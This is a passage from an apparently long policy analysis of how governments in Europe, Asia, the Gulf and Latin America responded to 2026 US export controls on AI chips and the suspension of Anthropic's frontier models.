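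Unlike the chip cap, the suspension caused a real loss, though probably a small one. The Next Web describes British hospitals and financial firms that had built Fable 5 into their work and suddenly lost it. Such dependence can't have been very common or very deep, because the model had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. According to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, the economic harm was likely to grow only if the restriction continued and the alternatives fell much further behind. Cyber defence was the more serious problem, because a delay of a few months for ENISA gives attackers that much more time.

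While some European politicians wanted the models back, Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were inadequate. But a ban would not have protected Europe from attackers who had similar models.

### Laws, budgets and contracts

European leaders often cited the suspension as a reason to spend more on their own technology, but most of the measures they pointed to predated it.

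| Measure | Timing | Likely connection with the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund | Set up before June 2026 | None |
| EU Technological Sovereignty Package | Proposed on 3 June 2026 | None at first, but Virkkunen then used the suspension to urge quick adoption |
| French domestic intelligence replaces the American company Palantir with ChapsVision | Announced in June 2026 | Very little, because France had wanted a domestic supplier for years |
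| EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI | July 2026 | Plausible |

The sovereignty package includes two proposed laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, according to Digital Watch's *The EU’s Tech Sovereignty Package and the future of European digital power*. One part would favour European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI order* (2026). This would be a substantial change in procurement, but the Commission proposed the package nine days before the suspension, and the Parliament and member governments still had to agree to it.

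The July action plan is the measure that can most plausibly be called a response. It aims to improve Europe's ability to evaluate advanced models and to create structured ways of getting secure access to them, which Europe lacked in June. It does not give the EU power over any American developer.

The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, went further than the French government. Its *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) described the suspension as proof of a "kill switch". It called for public bodies to prefer European suppliers and for France and the EU to reserve part of their public computing power for frontier research. The council also pointed out that putting a data centre on French soil does not stop Washington from switching off the American service that runs in it, which undercuts many sovereignty projects.

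### Why the Commission signed Pax Silica

The Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration in the week of 25 June 2026, although European customers were still cut off from both models. EU governments had failed to agree on signing in March, and in April they could not set a date for a decision, Agence Europe reported. Their ambassadors approved it without discussion on 3 June, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US 'Pax silica' initiative* (2026).

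The European Commission joined Pax Silica mainly to get chips. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU had to secure its semiconductor supply chain, according to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026). Lacking access to two models was embarrassing, but without American chips Europe could not build its planned computing centres or train its own models. The Commission even presented the signature as a contribution to tech sovereignty in its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

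The Commission told member governments that it was joining on the understanding that the EU–US joint statement of August 2025 guaranteed access to advanced chips. It would ask Washington to confirm this "without any export restrictions", according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US*. The statement promises only that the United States will try to help once EU security requirements match US requirements. CEPA warned that Washington could use this wording to approve European data centres one at a time, which would in effect restore the old tiers.

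The Commission also worried about EU unity. Greece, Finland and Sweden had already signed on their own, according to Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026), and some governments feared that Washington would try to divide them. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands firmly supported joining as a bloc. France was the main sceptic and described the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe. But it denied that it alone had held up the decision, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*.

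Signing required little, which was probably the deciding factor. The declaration is not binding, and the Commission stated that joining would not affect the EU's regulatory autonomy or its controls on exports and foreign investment. Washington had pressed Brussels to join for months, according to Decode39's *Why Europe is joining Pax Silica*, so refusing would have annoyed it without restoring access to any model.

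A week later, an EU delegation was in the United States to plan a wider dialogue on technology, including frontier models and chip supplies. Regnier said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The Trump administration openly disliked Europe's AI rules, and Regnier's remark was a warning not to expect changes to EU technology law in return for access.

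In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), the EU had already promised not to charge network usage fees, to make its carbon border levy more flexible, to soften parts of its law on companies' supply chains, and to align its technology security requirements with American ones. But the statement does not mention the EU's AI Act, and there is no sign that the Commission offered to change that law in exchange for access to Mythos 5.

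### Dutch chipmaking machines

Europe's strongest source of leverage is ASML, a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. It is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that factories use to make the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's.

The Dutch government has worked with Washington to use this power against China. It has kept extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, under American pressure. In September 2023 it began requiring licences for the more advanced machines of an older type, and a year later it extended the requirement to more of them. Epoch AI attributes most of China's shortfall in AI chips to controls on chipmaking machines and memory, so Dutch cooperation has probably done more for the American lead than a cap on chips for Poland could.

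Using the same power against the United States would be much harder. Hoos told Science|Business that an attempt could badly damage or even destroy ASML. The company depends on American parts, including a light source from San Diego, so Washington could retaliate. Cutting deliveries would also hurt the Taiwanese factories that make the chips Europe wants to buy. The effect would be slow, because factories can keep using the machines they have, whereas Anthropic's customers lost their models in a day.

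In addition, the Dutch government, not the Commission, decides on the licences, and the Netherlands was among the strongest supporters of Pax Silica. There is no sign that it threatened to withhold machines in either dispute.

The German Marshall Fund argues that no export control system for frontier AI can work without the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and that they should therefore help write the rules. The Netherlands could plausibly offer further cooperation on China if Washington promised to consult it before the next suspension. This would serve both sides better than a threat, but Washington has so far obtained Dutch cooperation without making such a promise.

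### Whether the protests changed anything

Poland got the chip access it wanted. Under the rules of November 2026, a Polish company can buy GB300s for use in Poland without a licence, just as a German company can in Germany. It is unclear whether European protests were the reason.

The best evidence that European objections mattered comes from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). When it announced in May 2025 that it would drop the Diffusion Rule, it said the rule burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to a second tier. European governments had made the same complaint about relations, but so had others, and an administration that wanted to drop its predecessor's rule would naturally have mentioned any ally it could claim to be helping.

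The timing suggests that the change of administration mattered more than the Commission's objections. The Commission had already raised the same concerns with the Biden administration, which published the rule anyway. Nvidia and the American chip industry were also lobbying against the rule, and eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden's AI chip sales restrictions* describes the Commission's statement as joining their protests. Wójtowicz and Zaręba advised Poland to work with Nvidia, which was sensible but makes European influence even harder to separate from the industry's.

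The form of the reversal also suggests that European objections were not its main cause. Washington could have met those objections by moving the 17 countries to the favoured list, which Matthew Eitel of CEPA told Davies would be fairly easy if the political will existed. Instead, it abandoned the caps for every country. Nine months later, the Commerce Department drafted a global rule that would have put new conditions on large projects in Europe too, which suggests that the Commission's protest had little influence on the department.

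There is even less sign that Europe influenced the end of the model suspension. Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one. American officials indicated that any relief would probably apply worldwide, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, as it eventually did for Fable 5. When Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5 on 26 June, every organisation on his list was American. Meanwhile, Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and made promises to the government. An industry association that represents Amazon, Apple and Google had also objected to the order, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*. These developments explain the end of the suspension better than the Commission's statements do.

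Europe did better with narrow requests. ENISA got Mythos 5 after months of talks, though Anthropic had been willing to provide it before the suspension. The clearest case came in October 2026, when the White House dropped its request that developers withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. The request had singled out Britain, and the White House dropped it within about two weeks. Developers had not objected to it, so industry lobbying is a less likely explanation. What persuaded the White House is unclear, but Britain could offer useful findings from its tests of American models.

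## How governments in Asia, the Gulf and Latin America reacted

The chip rule of November 2026 did not affect European buyers but listed Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips there. The five governments had more reason to protest than Poland, whose cap never stopped a sale, but their responses were much more polite. Most of them promised to cooperate and asked Washington for details.

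### Singapore

Singapore could reasonably have expected better treatment. It was one of the first seven signatories of Pax Silica, and it had already let American officials check how a local company used its chips. In June 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inspected goods and documents at that company, Megaspeed, which American officials suspect of diverting chips to China (Tham, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026). Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, visited Washington on 12 and 13 November 2026, and the two governments agreed to keep discussing the case (Garekar, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, 2026), but BIS announced the rule three days later.

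The government responded by defending Singapore's reputation as "a trusted international business hub", according to Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026). Teo also asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses, as Ng (2026) reports in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. This presumably means that companies that pass American checks could keep buying chips without long delays, even while BIS treats the country as risky. BIS has approved individual buyers in advance before, through its validated end user programme. On 17 November Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements.

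Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate American checks on companies in Singapore, but said that his country does not enforce other countries' export controls. Lying to a supplier is still a crime under Singaporean law. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. But a company that openly rented American chips to a Chinese customer would have deceived nobody, so Singapore would have had no obvious charge to bring. In the Megaspeed inquiry, the police investigated a former executive over possible false declarations but gave her only a stern warning for providing inaccurate information, and the government barred her from returning.

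Wong was fairly relaxed about chips that only pass through Singapore on paper. In 2025 the country accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but only about 1% of the chips' use, because most of the chips go straight from the factory to another country. He expected Singapore to lose some of this business and thought it could manage the loss. He was more concerned about the chips that companies and data centres use in Singapore, which are few enough for inspectors to check.

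Washington gave its most encouraging reply on 1 December, when Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation and said, "We want Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). This is more than Washington has offered most of its partners. If the standard became a condition for licences, Singapore could help set the requirements for its own companies. But Helberg did not promise to take Singapore off the list, and the decision is not his, because the Commerce Department issues the licences.

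### Malaysia

Malaysia has the most to lose. In the first nine months of 2026, it approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing, which was 35% of all the investment it approved, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Some of the money was in doubt before BIS published the rule. On 13 November, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres had stopped (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026).

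An anonymous Shanghai-based manager who had worked on a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built, though this is one person's guess. He said operators had reserved far more electricity than they needed at the time, partly for future Chinese customers, because they expected to profit even after paying penalties for unused power. Cancelled projects could therefore leave Malaysian grid suppliers with less demand than they had planned for. A property consultant in Johor, the main data-centre region, was less pessimistic, saying investors had become more selective rather than leaving.

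Two days after the announcement, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply with the US AI chip rules. He said Malaysia would ask Washington to clarify the rules on licensing and on services to third parties, then inform all 117 approved projects, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He had seen no evidence that tenants in Malaysia had illegally re-exported chips and wanted names and shipping documents before accusing anyone. His government still began reviewing past shipments with help from customs, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026).

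Malaysia had already tightened its own law in July 2025, requiring a permit and 30 days' notice from anyone who exports American AI chips from the country or moves them through it. The rule applies only to chips that move, so it does not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in Johor. When Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on 24 November 2026, the trade ministry had data-centre operators told not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. Malaysia was therefore helping to apply an American list within a day of its publication, which weakens the usual claim that countries in the region do not enforce foreign controls.

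Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). But he refused to accept any condition that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets.

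Taken literally, the concession is large, because American companies assemble and test chips in Malaysia for customers all over the world. But it concerns a different problem from the November rule, which restricts which chips enter Malaysia and who can rent them, and does not stop a Chinese company from building a factory there. Anwar was defending Chinese investment, which Washington had not banned, while his trade minister told data centres to follow the rule, even though they could lose their Chinese customers by doing so.

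### Thailand and Indonesia

Thai officials disagreed with outside experts about how much the rule would hurt. In Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026), Narit Therdsteerasukdi, who heads Thailand's investment board, expected no real problem because Thailand's main rivals face the same rule and its biggest digital investors are American companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The Bank of Thailand also forecast a limited impact, though with conditions, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026).

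The Thailand Development Research Institute, a think tank, was more worried. According to Bangkokbiznews' *'TDRI' ชี้สหรัฐยกระดับคุมส่งออกชิป* (2026), it estimated that the rule affects data-centre projects worth 750 billion baht, over $20 billion. It said the risk depends on how much a project relies on American technology and how close it is to Chinese companies.

Both views can be right, because the rule exempts American companies operating in Thailand but not their Thai competitors. Analysts cited in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) think some corporate customers may move to American cloud companies to improve their chances of getting the latest chips. Narit's comparison with rivals is also incomplete, since a data centre in the Philippines needs a licence only if it has large Chinese customers.

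Thai officials also pointed out that only 0.7% of the country's chip imports come from the United States. That figure is misleading because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, and the American rules cover them wherever they come from.

Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country did not want to be a hub for moving chips to China and would examine data centres more closely.

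Indonesia at first said only that it was reviewing the rule and asking companies about the effects. By 27 November its communication minister, Meutya Hafid, had measures ready in response, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's local office in an inquiry requested by the FBI and found server racks with missing processors. Four days after Hafid's announcement, the United States was ready to set up secure cooperation with Indonesia on AI exports, according to Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026). This is an offer to negotiate, and Indonesian buyers still need licences.

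Indonesian companies could lose deals like one the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025. It said that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which a Shanghai AI company was due to use. If each chip is about as powerful as a B200, together they have roughly seven times the computing power that a data centre can now rent to Chinese customers without a licence. The purchase cost about $100 million, so even a modest project can be far over the limit.

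All three countries had already promised in 2025 trade statements or agreements to work with Washington on export controls, mainly in return for lower tariffs. All three were still put on the November list, and BIS did not say what further cooperation would keep them off it.

### Brazil

Brazil is an unusual inclusion on the list because American investigators have mostly traced smuggling through Asia. The rule gives no separate reason for including it. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) gives a project at the port of Pecém, in the north-east, as the most likely explanation. TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is Chinese, announced in December 2025 that it would invest more than 200 billion reais in a data centre there.

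This explanation is plausible, but BIS did not need to list Brazil to control most uses of the site, because the worldwide part of the rule already requires a licence for a data centre that rents a lot of computing power to a Chinese company. One possible reason for the listing is that BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, and recommending videos is a large part of TikTok's business. A countrywide licence requirement would let officials examine the shipments anyway. It also applies to Brazilian companies that have no Chinese customers.

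President Lula's government in Brazil said it was assessing the impact of the US chip rule, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The two countries were already in a wider trade dispute. In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, partly over the prosecution of his ally, former Brazilian president Jair Bolsonaro. The Trump administration also opened a trade investigation that covered Brazil's treatment of American technology companies. When BIS published the chip rule, Brazil's lower house was about to vote on a bill to regulate large technology companies.

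There is no evidence that Washington listed Brazil to punish it. But without a published reason, Brazilian officials can't easily rule that out, and they can't tell whether stricter customs checks would get the country removed from the list.

### India and Israel

Companies and officials in India and Israel objected to their countries' place in the Diffusion Rule's middle group. The India Electronics and Semiconductor Association expected little harm before 2027 but warned that the limits could delay or shrink data centres designed for several hundred thousand chips. Its timing was about right, since the Indian government's programme to give researchers and start-ups cheap computing power had reached about 38,000 processors by late 2025. Even if all of these had been as powerful as H100s and needed licences, they would have fitted under the three-year cap of 49,900, though leaving little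 room for private projects.

India took up the matter in wider talks with Washington. A month after the rule came out, Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi agreed to draw up a plan to build American AI infrastructure in India. Washington left India out of the first group of Pax Silica signatories in December 2025, then admitted it in February 2026. In a trade statement that month, the two governments said they would significantly increase trade in technology products, including graphics processors for data centres.

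Israel was among the first to sign Pax Silica and agreed a separate AI partnership with the United States in January 2026. It also signed the November 2026 declaration on protecting sensitive technology, but it is still outside the favoured group of countries that the Emirates joined in July.

An Indian or Israeli company can now buy the newest chips for use at home without a licence, provided it is not serving large Chinese customers. But that was also true in December 2024, before the Diffusion Rule. The agreements did not remove the caps, which the Trump administration had already abandoned for every country in May 2025. They may help both countries when Washington next changes its rules.

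### The Emirates' request for a say

Most governments asked for better treatment under American rules, but the Emirates also asked to help write them. Just after the June 2026 suspension, Omran Sharaf, the assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, told Axios that partners should be "included in the process" so that both sides would apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

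The practical argument for letting the UAE help write the rules is that Emirati customs officers and data-centre operators have to carry out many of the checks and know which ones would work. A government that has helped to write a rule may also enforce it more willingly. The risk for Washington is that a partner with a large data-centre business would argue for weak limits on renting out computing power.

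The Emirates have so far received better terms without a formal say in the rules. BIS dropped the licence requirement for G42 and other approved companies in July 2026, but it wrote the conditions itself and can still change the list. The working groups set up by the November declaration could let the Emirates and other signatories discuss common standards. Helberg's offer to Singapore goes further in principle, since he spoke of letting a partner shape a standard.

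### China

China has opposed the tiers from the start. When the United States announced the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, the Chinese commerce ministry called it a violation of trade rules and said it interfered with business between China and other countries. China warned of retaliation after the November 2026 rule, according to a report that Tham links to.

Beijing has also put pressure on companies that obey the United States. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules. The Chinese commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out such measures might be breaking Chinese law. A data-centre operator in Malaysia could therefore face American restrictions if it keeps a Chinese customer and Chinese penalties if it drops one. The American threat is more immediate, because the operator needs American chips, but many operators also have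 Chinese investors or suppliers.

China's main appeal to other countries is that it will share what the United States withholds. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, and offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries.

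So far China has shared models much more successfully than chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, then withdrew the statement within a day or so. Huawei said it had not sold any there. Its later plans to expand abroad ran into a shortage of chips at home. By contrast, anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model, as Singapore's national AI programme did when it chose Alibaba's Qwen.

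In October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Although the list is still a draft, exporters of the listed technologies must already register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

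Under the draft, a Thai bank could keep using a restricted Chinese model over the internet, but a Chinese company might need a licence to install the same model in the bank's data centre. The American order of June 2026 was stricter about online use because it treated a foreigner's connection to a model as an export.

The draft weakens China's claim to be the more open supplier. A government that chose Chinese technology to avoid American licences might have to apply for Chinese ones. It could still keep any open models it had already downloaded, and open models are the part of the Chinese offer that most countries use.

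### Which strategies have improved access

| Government | Main approach | Its own companies' access to the newest American chips, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia | Comply, tighten checks and ask for better terms | Worse than before November, because they need licences |
| Brazil | Assess the impact | Worse than before November, for the same reason |
| The Emirates | Bargain with investment, security and a break with Chinese suppliers | Better, with no licence needed for approved companies |
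| Qatar | Bargain over security terms | Better, with up to 100,000 chips agreed for its national AI company |
| India, Israel | Bargain as part of a wider partnership | No licence needed, as in 2024 |

Bargaining has worked best, but mainly for countries that started in a bad position. The Emirates have needed US licences since 2023, and most Emirati companies still do after years of negotiation and enormous investment promises. Philippine companies need none, although the Philippines offered nothing comparable. Staying off Washington's list is worth more than most deals for better treatment on it.

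The Gulf bargain is also hard to copy. Thailand could match the Emirates' security measures but not their promise of more than $1 trillion.

Compliance has not yet improved anyone's access in Southeast Asia. Three weeks is too short to judge whether it will, since G42 waited much longer for its first large approval. The American offers to Singapore and Indonesia suggest that cooperation at least makes American officials willing to listen. Refusing to cooperate would probably have been worse, because the Commerce Department has threatened further restrictions on governments that tolerate evasion.

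Building AI at home is slower and still requires a chip supplier. India's public computing programme gives researchers cheaper access to processors, but most are American designs. A country that trains its own models on them is partly protected from a repeat of the June suspension but still exposed to a change in the chip rules.

Buying from China has improved governments' access to models at little cost and without negotiation. For chips, threatening to buy from China has worked better than buying, but the threat is weak while Huawei can't meet demand in China. A government can usually have both American chips and Chinese models, since downloading Qwen does not affect its eligibility for an American licence under the published rules. Singapore has done this since 2025. Adopting Chinese models is the least expensive hedge available to the countries on the November list, but it does not provide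 the chips needed for a data centre in Johor.
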